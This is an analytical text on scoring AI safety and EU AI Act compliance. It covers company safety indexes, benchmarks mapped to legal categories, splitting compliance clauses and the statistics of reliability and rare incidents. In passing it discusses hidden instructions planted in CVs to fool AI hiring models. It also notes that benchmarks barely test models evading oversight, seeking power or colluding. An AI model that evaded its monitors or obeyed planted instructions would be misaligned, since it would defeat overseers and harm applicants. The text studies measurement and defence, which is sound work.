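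These scores rate policies, so they don't prove Microsoft's models are harder to steal. Amazon scored 74% in large part because it gives nearly three pages of detail about its security, including named encryption standards. None of the 12 companies scored above 10% for setting measurable targets, which Stelling and colleagues call key control indicators, for its deployment safeguards.

In the institute's index, the same bundle is one of four indicators in one of six domains. If the experts weighted indicators equally, the bundle would account for 1/24 of the total, or about 4%.

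### Falling scores and changing tests

A score can fall because a company got worse or because the test got harder. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's research centre CRFM, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, 17 fewer than the year before. Stanford HAI announced the result under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

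But the researchers had also added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and included four companies for the first time. These changes probably explain some of the drop. To find out how much, the researchers could rescore the earlier evidence under the new rules, or score the companies in both editions on only the unchanged indicators.

Scores may also depend on how researchers get their evidence. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own models, while the index team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, which leads both the institute's ranking and SaferAI's. A company that writes its own report can point to disclosures that an outsider might miss.

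Changes in the Future of Life Institute's grades are also hard to interpret. xAI fell from a D to an F between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the institute's AI Safety Index. Over the same period, the institute added an expert to its panel and added indicators for major incidents and military work to the current-harms domain. The panel had serious complaints about xAI, such as reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images of children, but xAI had also stopped answering the institute's survey.

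SaferAI says it now keeps its criteria fixed, so changes in its scores can reflect changes in the policies themselves. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many of its commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed the details of how it would monitor models after release. Both companies lost points. These edits don't prove that either company changed its practices, but Stelling and colleagues note that neither explained the edits well enough for outsiders to tell.

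Scores go out of date when companies change the documents being scored, even if the scoring method stays the same. SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic is based on a May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a version that no longer commits the company to pause on its own. The institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so those are a better starting point for comparing companies today.

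### Test questions as evidence of compliance

Researchers can test models directly instead of scoring the companies that make them. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to do this for the EU AI Act in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They turned six ethical principles from the Act's preamble, such as transparency and technical robustness, into technical requirements for language models. They then matched the requirements to existing benchmarks where they could and tested 12 models.

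Turning legal principles into measurable requirements was the difficult step. The Act calls for "appropriate traceability and explainability", for example, but researchers had no good test of whether a language model is explainable, and the word "appropriate" does not specify a passing score. The preamble mentions a seventh principle, accountability, without defining it, so the framework covers only six.

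Guldimann and colleagues found that smaller models generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and that nearly all the models struggled with fairness. They also found that tests of ability were comprehensive, but many privacy tests were too simple to be conclusive. A good privacy score might therefore reflect the simplicity of the test more than the model's handling of private data. Questioning a finished model also can't verify some safeguards. It can show that the model is easy to trick, but not whether anyone screened its training data.

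COMPL-AI evaluated 12 models that are now well out of date, and it was never an official compliance tool. It is still useful because it shows how many choices go into turning a legal principle into a percentage score. Guldimann and colleagues made those choices visible by labelling each technical requirement with the kinds of AI system it applies to.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) started instead from popular benchmarks and asked which legal concerns the questions cover. They took their list of concerns from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code names 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and nine propensities (what it tends to do).

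Researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Experts labelled a sample of 597, and the researchers used these labels to choose among three language models. The best one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the full set. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

| Questions per category | Categories |
|---|---|
| More than 30,000 | Making things up; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance |
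| 1,000 to 10,000 | Handling images, sound and other media; using abilities harmfully; encouraging lawbreaking |
| 100 to 999 | Long-term planning; conflict with human intentions; manipulation; control of machines; use of software tools; learning new tasks |
| 5 to 31 | Cyberattacks (31); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (17); seeking power (15); reasoning about itself (11); autonomy (5) |
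| None | Evading human oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research; colluding with other AI systems; conflict with other AI systems |

A broad category can make coverage look much better than it is. Prandi and colleagues grouped the categories under four large risks and found that questions related to "harmful manipulation" made up 88.2% of the total. Only 642 of these, or about one in 270, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive people. Nearly all the rest concern made-up answers or bias. Some questions may be counted twice, since the labels for all categories add up to about 213,000, more than the number of questions.

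Many questions also fit their categories loosely. Most questions about making things up are ordinary exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, where any wrong answer counts as an invention, even if the model simply lacked the information. "Reliability" means steady performance on hard problems in one benchmark and similar performance across school subjects in another. Almost all the bias questions come from BBQ. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ results correlate more closely with reasoning than with other tests of bias.

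The high kappa is less reassuring for the rare categories. A sample of 597 would probably contain none of the 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so it provides little evidence of how well the model recognises them. The finding that no questions cover evading oversight is still plausible, because none of the six benchmarks was designed to test it.

Some testing for these dangers falls outside the study by Prandi and colleagues, which covered six general benchmarks that developers often publish or that looked promising, and left out confidential work by specialist testers. The institute's experts credit Anthropic and OpenAI with substantial testing for dangerous abilities. Counting questions is also a crude measure, since one realistic trial of whether a model evades its monitors could be more informative than a thousand multiple-choice questions. The results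 are best read as a warning against presenting ordinary benchmark scores as proof of compliance with the code.

### Laws and policies as a measure of countries

Country scores measure the safeguards in any particular AI system even less directly. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores 135 countries on 38 indicators. Government policy makes up 60% of the score, civil society's involvement 10%, and background conditions such as cybersecurity and consumer protection 30%. One of the background indicators is the rule of law score from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, so the dispute over what those indicators measure also applies to this index.

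"Safety and Security" is a single policy indicator among 17, each worth up to 22 points. A country can earn up to 12 points for the type of document it has adopted. Laws and formal policies earn the most, while a guideline earns seven and a draft earns one. Government initiatives can add six points. An implementing body, a plan, a budget and monitoring together add at most one. A country with the highest-scoring type of law could get 15 of the 22 points, or 68%, even with nobody to carry the law out.

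Adeleke and colleagues state that the index covers whether governance measures exist and what they are like, but does not directly assess whether they work or how AI affects people's rights.

The index does adjust for conduct in one way. It cuts a country's score by 4% if researchers have documented one case of the government using an AI system that poses unacceptable risks to rights or democracy, and by 10% if they have documented four or more. The index's designers wanted to stop good policies from fully offsetting such misuse, but the cut is small. A country with 80 points and four cases would drop to 72, still ahead of a country with 70 points and none. The adjustment also depends on somebody discovering the misuse, which is harder in a secretive country.

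An independent audit recalculated the ranking 47 times using different ways of normalising, weighting and combining the scores. Norway came first under every method used for the published ranges. About a third of countries moved more than ten places under the simpler, linear methods alone. Geometric means changed the ranking most, mainly because many countries have zeros. The auditors added 50 to each score before taking the geometric mean and subtracted it afterwards, so that a single zero would not reduce a country's total to zero. With this adjustment, two equally weighted scores of 0 and 100 give 37, compared with 0 for an ordinary geometric mean and 50 for an arithmetic one.

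The published ranges exclude the geometric means. They come from 15 arithmetic versions of the index, after the auditors removed each country's highest and lowest rank. Even so, China, ranked 42nd, has a range of 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, ranked 77th, has a range of 48th to 79th.

The auditors judged the index reliable and statistically coherent. They tested in part whether the indicators mostly correlate positively with one another, and singled out the low correlation of 0.14 between low-carbon electricity and the rule of law. But a low correlation is not a flaw in a formative score, which combines indicators that don't need to correlate. A country with a strong rule of law may still burn a lot of coal. The audit is good evidence of how stable the ranks are, but it can't show whether people in high-ranking countries suffer less harm from AI.

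According to the OECD (2026), the OECD.AI Index measures countries' AI capabilities and their progress in carrying out the organisation's recommendation on AI. It combines existing and new indicators on subjects that include research, infrastructure, jobs, skills and policy. A country could improve its position by building up its AI industry without doing anything to make AI safer. It is sensible for an economic organisation to track this, but the result is not a safety rating.

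### Comparing scores with incidents

Investors could compare governance ratings with later lawsuits and restated accounts, as Daines and colleagues did. AI scores need a similar test against later harm. When Stelling and colleagues describe what companies could gain by copying one another, they assume that better policies lower risk. They leave the link between documented promises and actual practice for future work.

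The institute's grades are based partly on past incidents, so researchers testing the grades would need to use incidents from after 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. They would also have to adjust for how many people use each company's products, since a popular chatbot will feature in more complaints than an obscure one with the same faults.

Nine companies are also very few for a statistical test. The correlation between grades and later incident rates would have to be at least 0.67 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, or about 0.58 with SaferAI's 12 companies. A test could easily miss a real but moderate correlation, so finding none would not show that the scores are useless.

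Researchers would learn more by pairing each domain with the harm it is supposed to prevent. They could compare grades for current harms with later incidents such as data leaks or dangerous advice, although the institute warns that many of these harms are hard to count or to trace to one company. They can't wait for outcomes to check the existential safety grade, because it concerns disasters that a company is supposed to prevent.

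## Deciding when to split a broad clause

Splitting a broad clause into several marks can show differences in risk that a single mark hides, but each extra mark needs its own evidence and somebody to judge it. Splitting all 72 subcategories of NIST's framework four ways would give assessors 288 marks to fill in. Splitting a clause makes sense only where the extra detail could change a decision.

### The exchange test

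Two versions of a system might each have all but one of the safeguards under a clause, with a different safeguard missing from each. If both versions get the same clause score but the plausible harm differs materially, the clause hides a difference in risk.

The invented medical systems X and Y are identical except that one uses data screening and the other uses differential privacy. Both score 75% for compliance, but X's expected yearly loss is €164,000 and Y's is €29,000.

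Few builders have figures this exact, but rough ranges are often enough. If losses from different kinds of attack simply add up, gaining safeguard *i* and losing safeguard *j* lowers the expected loss by

*r*ᵢ*L*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ*L*ⱼ

where *L* is the loss from each kind of attack without its safeguard and *r* is the share of that loss the safeguard removes. Suppose a builder knows only that confidentiality attacks would cost between €100,000 and €250,000 a year, that data poisoning would cost between €5,000 and €20,000, and that each safeguard removes 90%. The exchange then saves at least 0.9 × (100,000 − 20,000) = €72,000. Most buyers would want to know about a difference of that size, so the builder can split the clause without better estimates.

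A clause with ten safeguards has 45 possible pairs, but the builder only has to compare the safeguard that removes the most loss with the one that removes the least. If exchanging those two makes no material difference, no other exchange will. This shortcut doesn't work when safeguards affect one another. For example, a second filter for doctored CVs adds much less when the first filter is good, so the builder should try the exchange from several starting points.

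Builders should decide how large a difference counts as material before they look at the results, preferably by asking what would change someone's decision to buy, inspect or repair something. They should also consider who bears the harm. One missing safeguard might cost an employer €50,000 in bad hires, while another might cause €50,000 of harm to applicants whose medical details leak. The total harm is the same whichever safeguard is missing, but the difference matters to the applicants.

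Whether to split a clause can depend on how people use the system. Defences against manipulated inputs matter much more for a hiring system than for one that takes its inputs from a sealed sensor. If a clause hides a material difference in any common use, it is probably simplest to split it for every use and vary the weights by use, so that firms still answer the same questions.

### Where to divide a clause

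The exchange test identifies clauses that need splitting, but the builder still has to decide where to divide them. Safeguards are good candidates for separate marks if they address different risk routes, fail in different ways, need different evidence or have different owners. Under Article 15(5), the four kinds of attack differ in all of these respects:

| Risk route | How the usual safeguard can fail | Evidence that it works | Likely owner |
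|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The doctored examples look ordinary | Plant known bad examples and count how many the screening catches | Data engineers |
| Model poisoning | The publisher signed a file that someone had already altered | Try to load an altered model | Whoever approves outside software |
| Adversarial examples | An attacker finds a kind of input that the developer never trained against | Attack the finished model | Model developers |
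| Confidentiality attacks | Engineers added too little noise during training | Try to tell whether known records were in the training data | Privacy team |

The clause therefore needs at least four marks. A fifth could cover the plan for responding to an attack, since one plan usually serves all four routes and a firm should not get credit for it four times. There is little reason to divide the marks further. For example, different wordings of a hidden instruction in a CV don't need separate marks, because they exploit the same weakness and the same people would test and fix it.

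The strongest reasons to split a clause are differences in risk routes and ways of failing, because these concern the danger itself. Even on the same route, separate marks can be useful if two safeguards fail differently. For example, a filter may miss unfamiliar wording, while a recruiter double-checking the top-ranked CVs may miss a problem because they are in a hurry. A more practical reason to split a clause is that its safeguards need different evidence. If one requires a week of attack trials and another only a glance at a document, an assessor who gives them a joint mark will be tempted to rely on the document.

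The weakest reason to split a clause is that different teams are responsible for the risks it covers. Separate scores help a manager see which team has to act, but a company can reorganise its teams without changing its risks.

Article 18 of the AI Act isn't worth splitting. It requires providers to keep certain documents available to the authorities for ten years after a system goes on the market. These include the technical documentation, the quality management documentation and the EU declaration of conformity. Losing one document instead of another would inconvenience an inspector differently, but it would hardly change the expected harm to the people affected by the system. The documents are probably in the same archive, and an assessor can check them all in one visit. A single mark with a note of any missing documents is enough.

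### What splitting costs in reliability

Splitting a score usually means that each new score is based on fewer questions, which makes it more vulnerable to error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between firms. The Spearman-Brown formula, *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), predicts how reliability changes with the number of questions, *k*, given the average correlation between them, *r*. It is the same as the formula for Cronbach's alpha.

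A score from eight questions that correlate with each other at 0.3 has a reliability of 2.4 / 3.1, or about 0.77. If a builder splits the questions into four pairs, each pair's score has a reliability of 0.6 / 1.3, or about 0.46, so more than half of its variation is noise. Raising each score's reliability to 0.77 would take eight questions per score, or 32 in all.

The formula fits only reflective measures, because it assumes that all the questions measure the same thing and counts any disagreement between the answers as error. Safeguards against different risks are formative parts of a firm's protection, so a firm can score well on one and poorly on another without either score being wrong. If scores for signature checks, data screening, adversarial training and differential privacy are uncorrelated across firms, the formula gives their total a reliability of zero, even if the assessor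 recorded each one correctly.

The questionnaire in *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention* includes an index of eight distinct barriers to reporting the side effects of medicines. The average correlation between the barriers was near zero and alpha was negative, so the study treats a single reliability figure for the index as meaningless and reports results for each barrier separately.

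Formative marks can still contain errors. Kruasom warns against confusing an exact sum with error-free components. Two assessors may disagree about whether a firm screens its data, just as sustainability raters disagree about the same company. Checking a formative mark requires measuring the same safeguard again, with a second assessor or a second trial. The mark's correlation with marks for other safeguards is not evidence of its accuracy, so the Spearman-Brown formula is useful only for questions about a single route.

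### When a separate mark is worth reporting

Educational testers have the same problem when schools ask for separate marks in algebra and geometry from a single mathematics test. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a way to decide. The target is the true subscore, meaning the mark a person would get on average over many equivalent tests. A subscore deserves reporting only if it estimates the true subscore better than the total does:

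corr(true subscore, observed subscore)² > corr(true subscore, observed total)²

The left-hand side equals the subscore's reliability. The total score can predict a skill better than the subscore does because it is based on many more questions. For example, if people who are good at geometry are nearly always good at algebra, a long test of both may predict someone's geometry ability better than a handful of geometry questions.

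Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, applied the rule to an American test for future primary school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects:

| Subject | Accuracy of the subscore | Accuracy of the total | Report separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 | No |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | No |
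| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | No |

Results like this are common. Sinharay had earlier examined 25 tests and found that 16 had no subscore worth reporting by this rule. Simulations suggested that, to be worth reporting, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 after correction for measurement error.

Subscores based on only a few questions can easily mislead people about strengths and weaknesses. Sinharay and colleagues split the teachers' test into three similar versions, each with ten mathematics questions and ten science questions. They picked 384 people who looked strong in mathematics and weak in science on the first version. On each of the other two, only 68% of them scored higher in mathematics than in science. Of 373 people with the opposite pattern, only about half scored higher in science again, partly because the science questions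 were harder on average. Subscores could be just as misleading when a firm looks strong on data poisoning and weak on manipulated inputs after a few questions.

Narrower subjects need fewer questions, however. In one personality questionnaire, 30 subscores with only eight questions each had an average reliability of 0.75. Sinharay and colleagues attribute this to traits such as gregariousness being more focused than a school subject like mathematics. Resistance to a single kind of attack may well be focused enough to measure reliably with few questions too.

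Whether Haberman's rule supports splitting a compliance score depends mainly on how closely results for the different attacks are related. Suppose a builder has two questions on each of the four attacks in Article 15(5), and the two questions in each pair correlate at 0.3. The mark for each attack then has a reliability of 0.46. If questions about different attacks also correlate at 0.3, the total predicts the true mark for each attack with an accuracy of 0.77, so the builder should report only the total. If questions about different attacks are uncorrelated, the total's accuracy falls to 0.12, well below the 0.46 for the separate marks. If all the questions have equal variance, the total and the separate marks are equally accurate when questions about different attacks correlate at about 0.17.

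A new compliance scheme won't have results from enough firms to estimate these correlations well. Until it does, its builders can use the exchange test to decide whether to split a clause, and publish each mark with a margin of error.

Haberman also suggested estimating a candidate's true subscore from the subscore and the total together, which is often more accurate on average than using either score alone. Sinharay and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary candidate who scored 12 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, but did nearly as well as the average candidate overall. Her mathematics score alone gives an estimate of 13.1 for her true subscore, her total alone gives 18.3, and the best combination of the two gives about 14.4.

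Combined estimates are harder to justify in a compliance file. If firms that vet their training data usually also defend against manipulated inputs, a combined estimate would raise Firm A's mark for a defence it doesn't have.

### The case for leaving clauses broad

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A rule sets out in advance what people must do, such as driving no faster than 50 kilometres an hour, while a standard, such as driving at a safe speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards what was required. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. People are also more likely to do what the law requires if they can find out at little cost what that is.

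*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes a good case for starting broad when regulating the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It recommends that regulators begin mainly with high-level principles, supervise closely how developers apply them, and make the requirements more specific as knowledge improves. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage developers to tick boxes.

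Article 15(5) has the advantages of a principle. A clause about attacks that exploit a system's weaknesses will still apply when someone invents a new attack, whereas a list of approved tests could be obsolete within a year. The clause also lets a provider use a defence the drafters had never heard of. And a provider can't comply just by buying every product on a list, because a regulator can still ask whether the provider's measures suit the circumstances.

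Schuett and colleagues base their advice on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong, and that the right level of detail can differ between requirements. For example, checking a signature on a downloaded file is a much more settled practice than stopping every hidden instruction in a CV.

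These are strong arguments for keeping the legal clause broad, but the score for it can still be detailed. The law can require "appropriate" protection while an assessor marks each kind of attack separately. If a new attack appears, the score's designers can add a line for it without waiting for Parliament to amend the Act.

A score can be detailed without relying on rigid rules. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a legal command is from when someone supplies that detail. Assessors could judge, case by case, whether protection against data poisoning is adequate, then do the same for each of the other three attacks. The scheme would have four marks without fixing a threshold for any of them in advance.

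The EU already puts much of its technical detail in harmonised standards rather than in the law itself. A provider that follows one can generally presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In October 2026 the European Commission announced that the EU's Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems. The standard covers how a provider runs its work, so the detail for Article 15(5) has to come from elsewhere.

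Moving detail out of the law can also hide it from the public. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The same concern applies to a private company's scoring rules, which can determine in practice what "appropriate" means. Whoever splits a clause should at least publish the split and the reasons for it.

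Box-ticking remains a danger because firms will aim for whatever earns a mark. A detailed score should include a line for risks that its list doesn't cover and give credit for unlisted safeguards that do the same job as listed ones. The regulator should also remain free to find that a firm with full marks has broken the law.

### Finer scoring in practice

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was one early attempt at finer scoring. It tested whether language models refuse risky requests, using risk categories drawn from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Its four broadest categories divide into 16, then 45, and finally 314. Three earlier safety benchmarks covered between about 25% and 71% of the 45 categories, and none of the three covered automated decisions about people, such as whether someone should get a loan.

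The 22 models in the study are now far out of date, but the results show how much a broad category can hide. Models refused most requests for hate speech. Nearly all of them refused when it was about age, but many were much more willing to write it about gender, occupation or genetic information. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generally refused to make automated decisions about people, but it refused less often when asked to decide who should be eligible for education. A developer who saw only the broader scores would not have known what to fix.

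This detail took a lot of manual work. Zeng and colleagues used language models to help write 5 to 10 basic requests for each of the 314 categories, and typically edited each request two or three times. That makes at least 3,000 rounds of editing. They also had to prepare separate grading instructions for every category, and people edited about 30% of them. The separate instructions seem to have been worth the effort, since the automatic grader agreed with human graders more closely (a kappa of 0.86) than a grader in another study that used the same instructions for every category (0.69).

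Even so, the 5,694 requests average only about 18 per category. If a model refuses half the requests in a category, the margin of error is roughly 23 percentage points either way, and probably more, because many requests are rewordings of one another. Large gaps between fine categories are informative, but small ones could easily be noise. Refusal is also not always the right response, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge.

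*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, divides these into 48 narrower ones and links them to 66 verification activities that an assessor could carry out. Of these activities, 53 check processes, documents or other organisational measures, and 13 test how the system or its data behaves.

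Listing 66 activities did not add detail where Article 15(5) needs it. Robustness to attacks gets a single activity, red teaming, while record-keeping gets four and technical documentation gets five. If all activities had equal weight, record-keeping would count four times as much as resistance to all kinds of attack. An assessor could also mark red teaming as done after testing only with manipulated inputs. Other requirements include records of where the data came from, but these don't show whether poisoned data would get through.

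Buscemi and colleagues applied their list to an AI system that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of vehicles made by the Swedish manufacturer Scania. The entry for red teaming reports tests with synthetic attacks but gives no success rate. Many other entries describe what the team should do, such as set retention periods for logs, instead of what it found. The case shows that the list can organise an assessment of a real product, but Buscemi and colleagues give no figures for how much staff time the assessment takes or how well two assessors would agree.

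In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) went further and gave each control a metric and a threshold. They extended OSCAL, a NIST format that lets software read security controls and the results of checking them. The US government already requires it of cloud services seeking authorisation. Their 16 additions include the risk a control addresses and the reason for its threshold. For Article 15(5), such a control might record the share of doctored CVs that fool the ranking model, the maximum acceptable share and a link to the risk of manipulated inputs.

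They tried the format on two systems. The first was a simple credit-scoring model, trained on 1,000 records from a public German dataset, with five controls:

| Control | Result | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between the two outcomes in the data | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Ratio of outcome rates between men and women in the data | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Ratio of outcome rates between age groups in the data | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
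| Accuracy of the model | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Gap between men and women in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

A single fairness score could have hidden the failure on age. The developers' adjustment to the training had reduced the gap between men and women, as intended, but did not fix the age problem. With separate controls, the software could record the age problem as an open risk and stop the training run if the developers had configured it to.

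Precise thresholds also make small errors matter more. The results table gives the ratio between men and women as 0.818, a pass, but the calculation in the text, based on the rates for each group, gives 0.787, which would be a fail. Readers can spot the discrepancy because the study publishes the underlying rates, but a dashboard that showed only a green tick would hide it.

The second system outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues measured its accuracy in three ways and broke the results down by patients' age and gender, which produced 37 rows. They report the number of rows but not how well the model did. The study shows that the format can hold detailed evidence, but it doesn't test the hardest part of Article 15(5), because neither system had a control for resistance to attacks.

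The credit-scoring run used only four processors and 2.1 gigabytes of memory, and emitted about two grams of carbon dioxide. Staff time probably costs more, but Cilla Ugarte, who founded the company that develops the software, and his colleagues give no figures for it. Someone has to choose and defend each threshold. The 0.80 threshold for men and women comes from an American guideline on employment discrimination, but the paper gives no reason for the looser 0.50 for age. No comparable guideline exists for how many doctored CVs a hiring system may let through, and getting engineers, lawyers and applicants' representatives to agree on a number could easily take longer than running the tests.

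## Tying scores to tests, incidents and losses

Separate scores for the four kinds of attack in Article 15(5) are only as reliable as the evidence that supports them. A firm can base a score on anything from a policy document to proof that fewer people suffer harm.

### Five levels of evidence

Take a firm that filters hidden instructions out of CVs before its model ranks them. The evidence for the filter could reach any of five levels (the costs are rough guesses for one system):

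| Level | Example | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document exists | A policy requires the filter for every CV | An hour of reading | The firm has decided to use the filter |
| The safeguard operates | Logs show that 99% of last year's CVs went through it | Access to the logs and a day or two of checking | Coverage, but not whether the filter catches anything |
| The safeguard passes a test | Testers submit 300 doctored CVs and count how many fool the model | Skilled testers for a week or more | Resistance to the kinds of attack they tried |
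| Incidents fall | Firms with the filter suffer fewer successful deceptions than similar firms without it | Years of honest records from many firms | Whether the filter works against real applicants |
| Harm falls | Fewer qualified applicants lose jobs to people who cheated | All of the above, plus follow-up of the people affected | Whether the filter prevents the harm that matters |

A safeguard can exist without operating. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites interviews suggesting that some hospitals met accreditation criteria by sharing equipment or staff with other hospitals.

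A test can also be too easy. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies on security controls, describes an assessment of the British scheme Cyber Essentials. Researchers invented four firms and picked 200 known software vulnerabilities at random, 137 of which could have affected those firms. The scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137. But the researchers assumed that firms install updates promptly, and attackers exploit only about 5% of known vulnerabilities, which they don't choose at random. The 98.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of real attacks that the scheme stops.

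The level of evidence a score needs depends on whether the score is meant to measure adherence, protection or residual risk. A scorer can print the level used next to each score, such as "85%, from documents only".

Who collected the evidence also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of leading AI developers. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them at the lower levels, but at the highest they could rule out significant deception by it. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

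### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

A test result needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how large the danger is. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) therefore sets thresholds in pairs. One is for a key risk indicator, which measures how large a risk is, and the other is for a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards reduce it. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach the matching one. Together, the two thresholds should keep the risk within the developer's tolerance, the most risk the developer will accept.

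Suppose the hospital group with 40,000 applicants a year will tolerate 20 successful deceptions. If a share *a* of its *N* applicants try to trick the model, the largest acceptable success rate is

*s* = 20 / (*N* × *a*)

| Risk indicator: share of applicants who try | Attempts a year | Control indicator: largest share that may succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 5% |
| 2% | 800 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 0.5% |

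A filter that lets 4% of cheating attempts succeed is good enough when 1% of 40,000 applicants cheat, because only 16 get through. If a website then teaches everyone the trick and 10% try it, the same filter lets 160 through. A compliance score based on one fixed threshold for the filter would not change.

For the most capable AI models, the risk indicator usually measures an ability, for example through the model's score on tasks that experts chose because success would signal a real danger. If the developer can't reach the matching control threshold, the framework calls for halting development until it can. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* notes that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice they stay within their risk tolerance mainly by limiting what the model can do.

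The pairs mean little without a stated tolerance, because a developer without one can pick whatever thresholds its safeguards already meet. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% for defining a tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

### The arithmetic of rare events

How many doctored CVs would testers have to submit to show that fewer than 2.5% succeed? If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that all of *n* independent attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

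(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The testers need 120 failed attempts in a row to support a limit of 2.5%, and 600 to support 0.5%. If one attempt succeeds, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need 190 attempts to support 2.5%. These limits assume that the test attacks resemble the real ones.

The same rule applies to incidents. If 50 firms each run a system for a year without an incident, the true rate could still be about 6% a year. The Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine developers, and the approximation is a little too rough for so few. By the exact formula, if all nine went a year without a serious incident, the true rate could still be 28% a year.

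Showing that one group of systems has fewer incidents than another takes far more data. For yearly rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of systems needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Yearly incident rates | Systems needed per group |
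|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

Comparisons of incidents therefore suit widely deployed systems. A supplier with 5,000 customers could switch on a new filter for a random half of them and compare the results a year later. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials in which researchers give some people access to AI and withhold it from others, but some of its warnings apply here too, such as that a model update halfway through can spoil the comparison. The guidelines also set a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the 2,300 to about 3,900.

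There are too few frontier developers to check, by comparing companies, whether better safeguards go with fewer thefts of model weights. But a developer with millions of users can still compare how well its safeguards prevent frequent harms, such as dangerous medical advice, by using conversations as the unit of comparison.

### Hospital accreditation and patient outcomes

Hospitals are numerous enough for this kind of check, and their accreditation resembles an AI compliance certificate. US hospitals must pass an inspection to receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. About three quarters pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, to inspect them, and state agencies inspect the rest.

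*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones. The study used 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 or over and adjusted for patient and hospital characteristics.

| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
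| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only medical readmissions and patients' ratings differed significantly, and the ratings favoured the state-inspected hospitals. Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality.

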